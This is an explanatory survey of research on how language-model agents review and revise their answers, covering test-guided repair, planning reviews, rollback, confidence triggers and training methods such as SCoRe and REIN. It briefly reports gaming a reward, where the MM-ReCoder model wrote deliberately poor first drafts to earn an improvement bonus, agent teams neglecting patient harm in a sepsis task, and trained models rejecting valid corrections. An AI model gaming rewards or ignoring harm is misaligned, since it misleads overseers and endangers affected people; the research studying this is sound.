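Before each move, the agent sees the current rules and its reflections on similar positions. Rada and Lisý trained each version of the agent's memory on 100 games and repeated the process ten times. By the end, the agent drew 81.8% of its games when it stored moves with only the final result, 82.6% with reflections and 86.8% with reflections and rules. It wrote fewer tokens per move with reflections and rules than with only the final result, so longer reasoning does not explain the gain.

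The five-point improvement over the simple memory was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.018), as was the gain from adding rules to reflections (p = 0.039). Reflections alone made almost no difference. No version produced rules without reflections, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rules depended on the judgements of individual moves or could have come from the game results alone. Rada and Lisý tested REAPER only on this game and this model, which they ran at medium reasoning effort to leave more room for improvement.

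## What outside evidence makes a review correct errors?

A harness can use outside evidence to select which answers to reopen, and the model can use it to find what is wrong with them. A failed test, for example, marks a patch as suspect even if the error message doesn't help the model fix the fault.

### Which patches does a test suite reopen?

Suppose a coding agent writes 100 patches, of which 70 are correct. The harness runs a test suite on each patch and has the agent revise those that fail. The suite catches 24 of the 30 incorrect patches. Seven correct patches also fail, perhaps because a test requires exact wording in an error message.

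| | Right patches | Wrong patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the tests (reopened) | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| Pass the tests (accepted) | 63 | 6 | 69 |

Of the reopened patches, 77% are wrong, compared with 30% of all patches, so the agent has many more wrong patches to fix than correct ones to break. In the worst case, it breaks all seven correct patches by changing them to satisfy the faulty tests. The review then increases the number of correct patches only if the agent fixes more than seven (29%) of the 24 wrong ones. If it fixes half of them, the number of correct patches rises to 70 + 12 − 7 = 75. That number can never exceed 94, because the agent does not review the six wrong patches that the tests missed.

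The tests help even an agent that can't tell right patches from wrong ones. Suppose it repairs half the wrong patches it revises and spoils half the right ones. If it revised all 100, the number of right patches would fall from 70 to 50, but if it revised only the 31 that failed the tests, the number would rise to 78 or 79.

In general, let d be the share of wrong answers that the signal catches and f the share of right answers that it wrongly flags. Counting only reopened answers, review raises accuracy if

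repair rate / corruption rate > A₀ / (1 − A₀) × f / d

In the example, tests lower the threshold from 2.33 to 2.33 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.29. With an oracle signal, f is zero, so any repair is a gain.

The six missed faults make up 8.7% of the accepted patches, which is a realistic share. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on the 500-problem "Verified" subset of *SWE-bench*, a widely used set of real software problems with tests for judging patches. On average, 7.8% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong.

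An agent working on a new problem often has to write its own tests, which can be much worse than tests it is given. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran generated tests against 82,579 candidate patches for 619 problems. In the best configuration, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix for 59.29% of the problems. They did this and also accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones for only 9.21%.

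### Running the program

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave an early measure of what test results add. In its method, Self-Debug, a model writes a program, explains it line by line and revises it, for up to ten rounds. The explanation imitates "rubber duck debugging", in which programmers find mistakes by explaining their code to a toy duck. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on MBPP and on TransCoder, a set of 560 programs to translate from C++ to Python.

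| Feedback | MBPP | TransCoder |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 72.8% | 77.3% |
| The model's own, without running tests (best version) | 76.4% | 78.4% |
| Whether the program passed | 78.8% | 80.9% |
| Detailed test results | 80.6% | 88.8% |
| Detailed test results and the model's explanation | 80.4% | 90.4% |

On TransCoder, showing the model the details of the failed tests helped much more than telling it only whether the program passed. However, the gains there overstate the method's benefit, because the same tests guided the review and graded the result, and the model revised only programs that had failed. On MBPP, the model saw only one of the three tests, so the smaller gain there is better evidence.

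Running tests still helps much stronger models, if the tests are good. In *ExecCritic* (2026), GPT-5.6 revised its patches using either tests it had generated or the benchmark's tests.

| | Before revision | With generated tests | With the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |

On SWE-bench Pro, the generated tests produced only 6% of the gain from the benchmark's tests. Even the benchmark's tests removed fewer than half of the errors on either set, so GPT-5.6 often could not fix a patch that the tests had shown to be wrong. *ExecCritic* also used a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-35B, as the repairer and changed only the source of the tests. Qwen's results got worse with its own tests and better with GPT-5.6's.

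The scores before revision come from a single attempt, so some of GPT-5.6's gain may be due to having another try. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the two effects in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After a program failed, the model tried again under one of four conditions:

- It saw only the task, as in a re-sampling baseline.
- It also saw its failed program and a notice, with no details, that it had failed.
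- It saw the failed program and the real test output.
- It saw all of this and wrote a reflection before trying again.

The real test output gave no measurable advantage over the empty notice used as a placebo. Starting over worked best for the two smaller models and about as well as the best alternative for the largest. When the models saw their failed program, they wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they did not. For these models, the tests helped detect failure, but seeing the old program hindered the search for a new solution.

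### Search results and calculators

*CRITIC* (2023) applied the same idea to tools in general. The model writes an answer, checks it with a tool, writes a critique based on the result and revises the answer. It stops when it judges the answer correct in a critique or reaches the round limit. The model learns the procedure from examples in its prompt, so it needs no extra training.

A calculator can show whether 180 divided by 4 is 45, but a search result is seldom as conclusive, because the model has to judge whether the source is reliable and answers the question. The model also chooses the query, and a poor query can hide contrary evidence, as Xiao and Yu found.

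Self-Debug had a similar difficulty with Spider, a set of questions that require a database query, because there were no tests. The model saw the first rows its query returned and had to decide whether they answered the question. GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 73.2% to 73.6%. Codex, an older OpenAI model, improved more, from 81.3% to 84.1%.

Reviews can also make a search agent answer more often without making its answers more reliable. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared their method of the same name with two older ones. They gave an agent based on GPT-4.1 a web search tool and 100 factual questions.

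| Review method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 16 | 12 |
| Reflexion | 79 | 20 | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 78 | 18 | 4 |
| PreFlect | 83 | 15 | 2 |

With Reflexion, the agent gave seven more right answers but also four more wrong ones, because it now almost never declined to answer. With PreFlect, it gave 11 more right answers without giving more wrong ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PreFlect and Self-Refine each produced 81 right answers, but PreFlect produced 13 wrong ones and Self-Refine 17.

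### Records of past failures

PreFlect's reviewer uses a list of errors that agents have made before. This is outside evidence about which mistakes are likely, although it doesn't show whether the current plan contains one. To make the list, Wang and colleagues ran an agent three times on each of a set of training questions and kept those with both successes and failures. A language model compared the runs and described the planning errors that separated them. After merging similar descriptions and removing narrow ones by hand, the researchers had three types of error:

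- failing to check an answer against every condition in the task
- choosing a tool that cannot do the job
- reading a source too superficially.

The agent checks its plan against this list before it acts and revises the plan if it finds a match. It can also make a new plan when it gets stuck, which it checks in the same way. In one task, it had to find the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed. After 14 steps without success, it planned to fetch an archived image of the page. During the review, it noted that its browsing tool could not retrieve images, so it read the page's archived source code instead and found the answer.

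Checking a plan in advance is especially useful when an action can't be undone. If the expense agent plans to pay a claim and then verify the receipt, a review of the plan can swap the two steps before the agent pays.

Wang and colleagues tested PreFlect on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. With GPT-4.1, the agent solved 46.1% without a review, 49.7% with either Reflexion or Self-Refine, and 58.2% with PreFlect. PreFlect also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 50.3% to 59.4%. GPT-4.1's score with PreFlect fell to 50.3% without the list of known errors and to 51.5% without the ability to make new plans. Both parts seem to matter, although these drops amount to only 13 and 11 tasks.

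The full method cost 17.6% more than the agent without a review, enough for a second attempt at fewer than one task in five. Extra attempts alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain. However, the reviewer found fault with 74% of the plans it checked, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how many of those plans would have worked.

Lessons from past failures have had a smaller effect in coding. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent that was not allowed to run tests reviewed its patches for all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, using checking procedures drawn from earlier failures. The review fixed eight of 93 wrong patches and broke two of 407 correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The benchmark may have missed some improvements. The review also changed 86 patches that passed the benchmark both before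 and after, and three of these failed an added test before the review but passed it afterward.

### Undoing the action and keeping the diagnosis

An agent that has acted on a wrong idea may have to undo its actions as well as correct the idea. For example, an expense agent that has filed 20 receipts under the wrong month has to learn the right month and move the receipts. Restoring an earlier version of the folders would undo the misfiling, but if the harness also restored the agent's earlier context, the agent could repeat the mistake.

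*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* therefore restores the environment and the agent's context while keeping notes on what went wrong. Its procedure makes three decisions:

1. **When to review.** The agent can request a review, and the harness also schedules them. After each review, the reviewer rates the urgency of the next from 0 to 1. With the default range of four to eight steps, a rating of 0.75 means another review after five steps.
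2. **Where to return.** The reviewing model finds the part of the history that probably contains the cause of the failure. It then picks the latest saved state in which the obstacle is absent, to preserve as much good work as possible.
3. **What to keep.** The notes record facts about the environment, progress in earlier attempts and the reason for the latest failure. They leave out the agent's current position and possessions, which the rollback may have changed.

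The same model acts and reviews, so the outside evidence comes from how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The harness also flags repeated actions and actions that had no effect.

The researchers tested the method on ALFWorld, GAIA and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. Its average success rate was 3.1 points above the best alternative with Qwen3-14B, 6.6 points with DeepSeek-V3 and 3.0 points with Qwen3.8-27B. With DeepSeek-V3, all four other recovery methods did worse on average than an agent with no recovery method. The method did worse than an alternative in one of the nine pairings of benchmark and model, GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where it solved 50.7% of tasks and Reflexion solved 52.6%.

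The next table shows what happened on ScienceWorld when the researchers removed parts of the method. All the results are for DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No recovery | 67.9% |
| Rollback without notes | 69.4% |
| Notes without rollback | 70.5% |
| Rollback with notes | 76.8% |

The combination gained 8.9 points, about twice the sum of the two separate gains. The evidence on timing is less consistent. The adjustable schedule solved 7.8 points more tasks than the fixed one when the agent could also request reviews, but 2.2 points fewer when it could not. Some of these differences may be due to chance. The method also works only where the harness can restore an earlier state, so it could move the receipts back but could not recall a payment or an email.

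### Review by another model

A different model can bring knowledge that the first one lacks. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had models explain why a program had failed its tests, then had the model that wrote the program revise it. Code Llama made better repairs with explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 than with its own, and GPT-3.5 did better with GPT-4's. The reviewers were all stronger than the models they helped, so this doesn't show that a different but no stronger model would help. A developer with access to the stronger model could also have it write the program itself.

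People explained the faults in GPT-4's programs better than GPT-4 did. Sixteen programmers explained the faults in 40 of its failed programs, and each program received two explanations. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6% of the time with these explanations and 33.3% with its own. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were clearly inaccurate, compared with seven of the 80 from people. GPT-4 had the test results in both cases, so poor diagnosis often limited its repairs.

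A second reviewer model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first misses 12 of 30 wrong patches, or 40%. A second model with the same miss rate would catch about seven of those 12 if its mistakes were independent. But if the first missed ten of the 12 because of a misunderstood requirement, and the second misunderstands it in the same way, the second can catch at most two. Agreement between the models would then add almost no evidence that a patch is correct, even though it would look like confirmation.

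Nor does better judgement make up for missing information: Park and Choi's strong judge failed because it couldn't see how users responded.

Adding reviewers can also leave nobody responsible for the whole result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

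Programs written by teams caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points for the two weaker models. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having a dedicated reviewer, a fellow programmer or the manager approve each programmer's work. None of these reviews reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were prompted to check the safety of the whole system.

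The researchers attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Averaged across models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams, but only four points higher after the researchers accounted for these behaviours.

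That analysis doesn't prove causation, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. Sonnet also had each program's results when it read the transcripts, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. In a second task, recommending news articles, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

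The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, who was a programmer responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. In the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. The reviewers could only approve work or request changes, so the lead's authority to fix problems may have mattered as much as the extra attention to safety.

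These results are indirect evidence about error correction because they measure how teams balanced safety against cost, and a program that treats fewer patients at least comes closer to the cost target. They also don't show whether reviewers from a different model family would have done better.

### When is a review worth its cost?

A review is worthwhile only if it corrects more errors than fresh attempts would for the same money. Suppose a fresh attempt solves 20% of the problems on which the first attempt failed, and a repair costs as much as two fresh attempts. If the attempts are independent, at least one of the two will solve 1 − 0.8² = 36% of those problems, so a repair has to succeed on more than 36% to be worthwhile. This assumes that a test can identify the correct attempt. Without a test, the harness would need another way to choose, such as a majority vote.

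In 2023, Olausson and colleagues compared repairing failed programs with writing fresh ones, matching the two strategies by the number of programs produced. On APPS, a set of programming problems, repair worked better when GPT-4 started with more programs and repaired each failure fewer times. It solved 5% more problems when it wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once than when it wrote 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each failure ten times, it solved 3% fewer than with 22 fresh programs.

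Later results depend on the model. Verma's fresh attempts used 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer tokens than repairs and did at least as well. On HumanEval, however, *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair matched or beat fresh attempts for three of four models and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. The exception was the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, which fits Verma's finding that small models do badly when they see their failed programs. The comparison allowed up to five repairs against five fresh samples. If repair stopped at the first success while the harness always generated all five samples, the token comparison would have favored repair.

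Developers of coding agents seem to prefer refining a failed attempt to starting several independent ones. Of nine agents that *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) classes as directed by a language model, six only refine, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI.

A harness can also save money by reviewing only doubtful steps. In Zhang, Choubey and colleagues' *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the model's own stated confidence triggers the review:

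1. With each action, the agent gives its confidence from 0 to 1 and explains its doubts. The harness keeps both in the context, so that later steps can take them into account.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 0.95, the harness carries out the action.
3. If not, the model reconsiders the action along three parallel paths, with its stated doubts in the prompt.
4. For each proposed action, the harness adds up the confidence of the paths that chose it and divides by three. It picks the action with the highest score.

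If two of three paths choose to open a drawer, with confidence 0.9 and 0.7, and the third chooses to search the desk, with confidence 0.95, each action's score is its total confidence divided by three. Opening the drawer wins with 0.53, against 0.32 for searching the desk. If the agent normally sees only its last few steps and the winning score is below the threshold, the harness loads the full history and repeats the review.

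The table shows success rates on 140 ALFWorld tasks and 140 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Simple review at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Majority vote among six samples at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Review triggered by low confidence | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| The same, with past confidence kept in the context | 74.3% | 42.9% |

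Reviewing fewer steps therefore worked better than reviewing all of them, but the triggered reviews were also more thorough. In the simple review, the model was only told to check its action, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of the trigger.

On ALFWorld, the full method solved 20 of the 51 tasks that the agent without review had failed (39%) and failed 5 of the 89 that agent had solved (6%). The two agents ran separately, so some of these changes would have happened without review. In one new failure, the agent correctly identified a pen, then questioned during the review whether it was a pencil. It went to look in a drawer and ran out of steps.

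Zhang, Choubey and colleagues also varied the threshold in a separate set of runs. These are the results when the agent could see its full history:

| Threshold | Steps reviewed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 35.2% | 87.1% |
| 0.85 | 35.5% | 87.9% |
| 0.90 | 77.3% | 92.1% |
| 0.95 | 82.8% | 90.0% |

When the threshold rose from 0.85 to 0.90, the number of reviews more than doubled and the agent solved about six more tasks. Raising it further to 0.95 added more reviews, but the agent solved about three fewer tasks. The paper's count of model calls almost exactly matches the number of reviewed steps here, so it seems to leave out the three parallel paths in each review and undercount the calls.

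The trigger is easy to apply because it needs no outside evidence, but it can't catch an error that the model is sure about. The model's confidence after a review is also a poor guide to whether the problem is solved. It rose in at least 91% of reviews at every threshold, and often rose more in failed tasks than in successful ones. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation", in which the agent doubts its plan, invents a plausible reason to continue and ends up confident in a wrong action.

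## Can models be trained to revise better?

Training a model to revise better could help where no outside evidence exists, whereas a harness has to obtain tests or search results for each review. One approach is to fine-tune the model to imitate examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) showed how this can fail and proposed an alternative called SCoRe.

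### What models learn from corrected answers

Kumar and colleagues worked with Gemini 1.5 Flash and MATH, a set of competition problems. They built their examples either by having the model review its own answers and keeping only the reviews that repaired an error, or by pairing a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

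The table gives percentages of all test problems, so the last two columns are not repair and corruption rates.

| Training examples | First answer right | Final answer right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful reviews | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful reviews and unchanged right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Paired answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
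| Paired answers and unchanged right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

When every training example showed a successful review, the model spoiled more right answers than it had before training. When the examples used paired answers and included right answers left unchanged, it corrected no wrong answers and spoiled no right ones. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", meaning that the model learns to give a good first answer and then change it little or not at all.

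Ordinary reinforcement learning had the same problem. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward either by correcting its errors or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. The first and revised answers both improved during training, but the gap between them did not grow. *PAG* (2025) also found that models changed their answers much less often as this kind of training continued.

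The other failure is distribution shift, in which the model learns to fix mistakes it no longer makes or never made. In programming, training on paired answers raised a Gemini model's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas the untrained model gained three points from the same kind of review.

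A model may also learn to attempt corrections without getting better at them. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, then disturbed its internal activity while it answered. The model tried again more often when it had been trained on more of these examples, but its new attempts were no more likely to be an improvement. The disturbance continued during those attempts, which may have limited their quality.

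### How SCoRe works

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning in two stages, and the model always practises on its own current answers:

1. The model answers a problem. It then receives an instruction that there might be an error, and writes a second answer.
2. In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward. A penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the untrained model, so the model can't succeed just by answering better the first time.
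3. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward. The second also earns a bonus of α × (second score − first score), where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A repair therefore earns α extra, a spoiled answer loses α, and an unchanged result earns no bonus.

On 500 MATH problems, the results were as follows.

| | Right first answers | Repaired | Spoiled | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
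| Before training | 263 | 23 | 79 | 207 |
| After SCoRe | 300 | 29 | 7 | 322 |

Review lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Kumar and colleagues report the 15.6-point difference as the gain in self-correction. Of the 115 additional right final answers, 72 came from review changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, 37 from better first answers and only six from review correcting more wrong answers. The share of right first answers that review made wrong fell from 30% to 2.3%, while the share of wrong first answers that it corrected rose from 9.7% to 14.5%, partly because there were fewer wrong first answers.

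A developer could have avoided the original damage by turning the review off, so a stricter test is to compare SCoRe with a model trained only to give good first answers. That model scored 61.8% without a review. SCoRe scored 64.4%, which is 2.6 points or 13 problems higher, but it has to answer every problem twice. In a test that allowed 32 answers per problem, the review did beat re-sampling. A vote among 32 fresh answers raised the score by 7.4 points, while 16 fresh answers with a review of each raised it by 10.5.

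Rewarding improvement is risky, because a model can improve more if it starts badly. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart, look at the resulting image and revise the code. When the reward depended only on the final version and a bonus for improvement, the model learned to write very poor first versions. Only 64.5% of them ran, compared with 91.8% without the bonus. The review then improved 87.5% of the charts, but from this lower starting point.

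Giving the first version some weight in the reward stopped this, but the model then repeated its code in 55.6% of cases. Training the revision first and then both versions worked better, much as in SCoRe. SCoRe's bonus does not seem to have caused deliberate errors, since first answers were 60.0% accurate with or without it.

### REIN: correct the answer or withhold it

A model that doubts its answer but can't find a better one could decline to answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *REIN*. In a single response, the model writes out its reasoning, reflects on whether its draft answer is reliable, and gives a final answer, which may be "I don't know".

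After some fine-tuning to teach the format, the model writes 16 responses to each training problem. Reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers and reflections that accurately judge the draft. It also rewards "I don't know" if none of the 16 responses is correct, and penalises it otherwise.

Huang, Yu and colleagues trained the model only on GSM8K, then tested it on GSM8K, 500 MATH problems, StrategyQA (yes/no questions that require several facts) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). The table shows what happened to Qwen2.5-7B's draft answers on all four sets.

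| Draft answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,399 | 22 | 33 | 2,454 |
| Wrong | 82 | 455 | 210 | 747 |
| Unreadable | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 2,481 | 477 | 262 | 3,220 |

The reported repair and corruption rates are 82 of 747 (11.0%) and 22 of 2,454 (0.9%). But the corruption rate leaves out 33 right answers that the model withheld. Users didn't receive those either, so the review lost 55 right answers, or 2.2%. The net gain is 82 − 55 = 27 right answers, which raises accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%.

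The larger effect is on wrong answers, which fell from 747 to 477, mostly because the model withheld them. It withheld 28% of its wrong drafts and only 1.3% of its right ones. An expense agent could pass such cases to a person. Of the 262 cases counted as withheld, 236 were explicit refusals and 26 were invalid replies, such as those with several different answers.

REIN was better at recognising errors than at fixing them. On each test set, the model endorsed no more than 15% of its wrong drafts when reflecting, yet 61% of all wrong drafts led to a wrong final answer. So in more than 300 cases, the model gave a wrong final answer even though it had not endorsed its draft. In one example, it solved x² − 4 = 0, noted in its reflection that it had listed only one of the two roots, and still answered with only that root.

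Huang, Yu and colleagues found that training models to go through more cycles of reflection and correction lowered accuracy on GSM8K, from 85.0% to 80.4% with two cycles and 77.9% with three, because the models became too cautious. The share of wrong drafts that the models endorsed also fell, from 11% to 8% with two cycles and 6% with three.

### Agent-Reflex: recovering from faulty tools

An agent may also have to recover from errors in what its tools return. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 557 simulated environments, such as online services with databases, and made their tools fail in ways copied from 24,510 real error messages. Nine models attempted tasks in these environments. Another model compared their successes with their failures and wrote rules for recovery.

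Dong and colleagues used these rules to create three kinds of training example for Qwen3-8B:

- For self-reflection, they returned to the first wrong step of a failed attempt and had the model continue with the relevant rule in its prompt.
- For skill recovery, the model started the whole task again with the rule.
- For user correction, a simulated user turned the rule into a message that told the agent what was wrong.

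They kept only attempts that completed the task. Before training, they removed the rule from the prompt but left the user's message, so the model had to learn to do without the rule. They then used reinforcement learning in a mixture of normal and faulty environments. During this stage, the same model also rescored each token of its actions with the rule in its prompt, and training made the tokens that scored higher with the rule more likely.

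The main test of recovery was AgentNoiseBench, which adds tool faults and confusing user behaviour to customer service tasks (τ²-Bench) and everyday errands such as ordering deliveries (VitaBench). NoisyAgent, an earlier method, also trains agents in faulty environments but rewards only the final result. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | τ²-Bench, normal | τ²-Bench, noisy | VitaBench, normal | VitaBench, noisy |
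|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 26.2 | 20.2 | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| NoisyAgent | 42.8 | 37.6 | 15.3 | 14.2 |
| Agent-Reflex | 62.1 | 45.9 | 17.5 | 12.3 |

Agent-Reflex has the best average under noise, at 29.1%, compared with 25.9% for NoisyAgent and 12.3% for the untrained model. Much of this lead reflects a better agent overall. On τ²-Bench, Agent-Reflex lost about a quarter of its successes to noise, about the same share as the untrained model, while NoisyAgent lost only an eighth. On VitaBench, Agent-Reflex lost 30% and the untrained model lost 61%, which is better evidence of improved recovery.

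Dong and colleagues then removed one part of the training at a time.

| Part removed | τ²-Bench, noisy | VitaBench, noisy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 12.3 |
| Self-reflection examples | 41.3 | 8.9 |
| Skill recovery examples | 42.4 | 10.2 |
| User correction examples | 43.0 | 10.9 |
| Rescoring with the rules | 43.7 | 9.5 |

The self-reflection examples mattered most on both sets, but the differences are small and the paper gives no margins of error. Removing a kind of example may also have left the model with less training data. Dong and colleagues don't report how often the agent corrected its own errors or abandoned a sound plan.

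### Better revision or better first answers?

Most of REIN's gain was already present in its drafts, before the review. The model averaged about 71% over the four test sets before training. After training, its drafts averaged 76.2% and its final answers 77.0%. In a controlled comparison on GSM8K, adding the reflection reward to otherwise identical training raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Self-Debias*, where they trained Qwen3-8B to correct reasoning based on social stereotypes. Before training, review lowered its average score on eight tests from 77.5 to 64.0. After training, its first answers scored between 80.6 and 81.7, depending on the stage, and review added at most 0.5 points. Training on long chains of thought had likewise improved first answers more than later corrections.

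SCoRe's programming results are a better example of improved revision. After training, Gemini 1.0 Pro's first-answer accuracy on HumanEval fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%, but its final-answer accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. Its repair rate nearly doubled, from 17% to 32%.

Training a model to answer doesn't automatically make it good at revising, or vice versa. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to do both. Without the revision training, the repair rate fell from 15.0% to 7.2%. With only the revision training, first answers became much worse.

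The clearest way to compare how well models revise is to give them all the same first answers. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) did this in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* to test a training method they call Self-Disagreement. In training, the model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, judges that argument and gives a final answer. It is rewarded for right answers and right judgements, and penalised equally for abandoning a right answer and for rejecting a valid correction.

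In the test, each model received the same first answers and the same counter-arguments, written by Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5. On nine benchmarks, Self-Disagreement raised average final accuracy by about 6 to 14 points over the untrained models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. Because the first answers were identical, the whole gain came from better decisions about them. The same models trained with SCoRe gained at most 1.4 points and did slightly worse than the untrained model in three of four comparisons.

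### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

SCoRe used MBPP for training, and its programming gain carried over to HumanEval, but both benchmarks consist of short Python problems. Abbasloo and Cheng's result suggests that the benefit doesn't extend to reviews that include a counter-argument, which SCoRe's training didn't include.

REIN improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on the three test sets not used in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same GSM8K problems improved it by 5.3 points, so most of that gain did not require reflection. Huang, Yu and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers revision fixed and how many right answers it made wrong on each set, so their results don't show whether the ability to revise carried over.

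The training method can matter more as tasks differ more from the training examples. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) trained models to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, either by imitating solutions that included reflection or by reinforcement learning. Both groups scored over 90% on three-digit by five-digit problems. With a six-digit number, the models trained by imitation fell to 49%, while those trained by reinforcement learning scored 90%. With a nine-digit number, the scores were 0% and 34%. These are final scores, so some of the difference may come from the first attempts rather than the revisions.

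*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) trained a 7B model to turn records of past attempts into better instructions for an agent. The trained model's instructions also worked better than the untrained model's on nearly all the kinds of household and game tasks left out of training. However, training models to reflect seems to change their general ability little. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), models trained to write better reflections scored about the same as before on unrelated tests.

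Training for revision also can't make up for a basic skill the model lacks. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that reasoned poorly in Korean, and the models did not learn to correct their answers in Korean.

### Can training reduce corruption without making models stubborn?

SCoRe raised the model's repair rate on both MATH and HumanEval and lowered its corruption rate. A model that never changed its answers would also avoid spoiling right ones, but it would repair none, so the two results together show that the model became more selective about what to change in these unaided reviews.

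Self-Disagreement involved a trade-off when the model faced outside challenges. Abbasloo and Cheng asked each model 327 questions and confronted it with answers from 17 challengers, most of them other language models. The table shows how often the model ended with the right answer when only the model or only the challenger had initially been right.

| Model | Model was right, challenger wrong | Challenger was right, model wrong |
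|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, before | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, after | 89.5% | 55.4% |

Training greatly reduced capitulation, but the models also rejected many more valid corrections, despite the equal penalties. Training also made Gemma better at choosing which answers to keep. When Abbasloo and Cheng biased the untrained Gemma towards its first answers until it switched as rarely as the trained version, its final accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than the trained version's with one outside challenger and 4.4 points lower with the other.

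Whether this training helps overall depends on how often the challenger is right. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by 35.6 points when the model was right and lowered it by 30.8 points when the challenger was right. If these effects stayed the same, training would help as long as the challenger was right in fewer than 35.6 / (35.6 + 30.8), or 54%, of such disputes. For Gemma, the limit is 63%. The training would therefore help an expense agent that often receives mistaken objections from employees, but an agent whose reviewer is nearly always right would make more errors.
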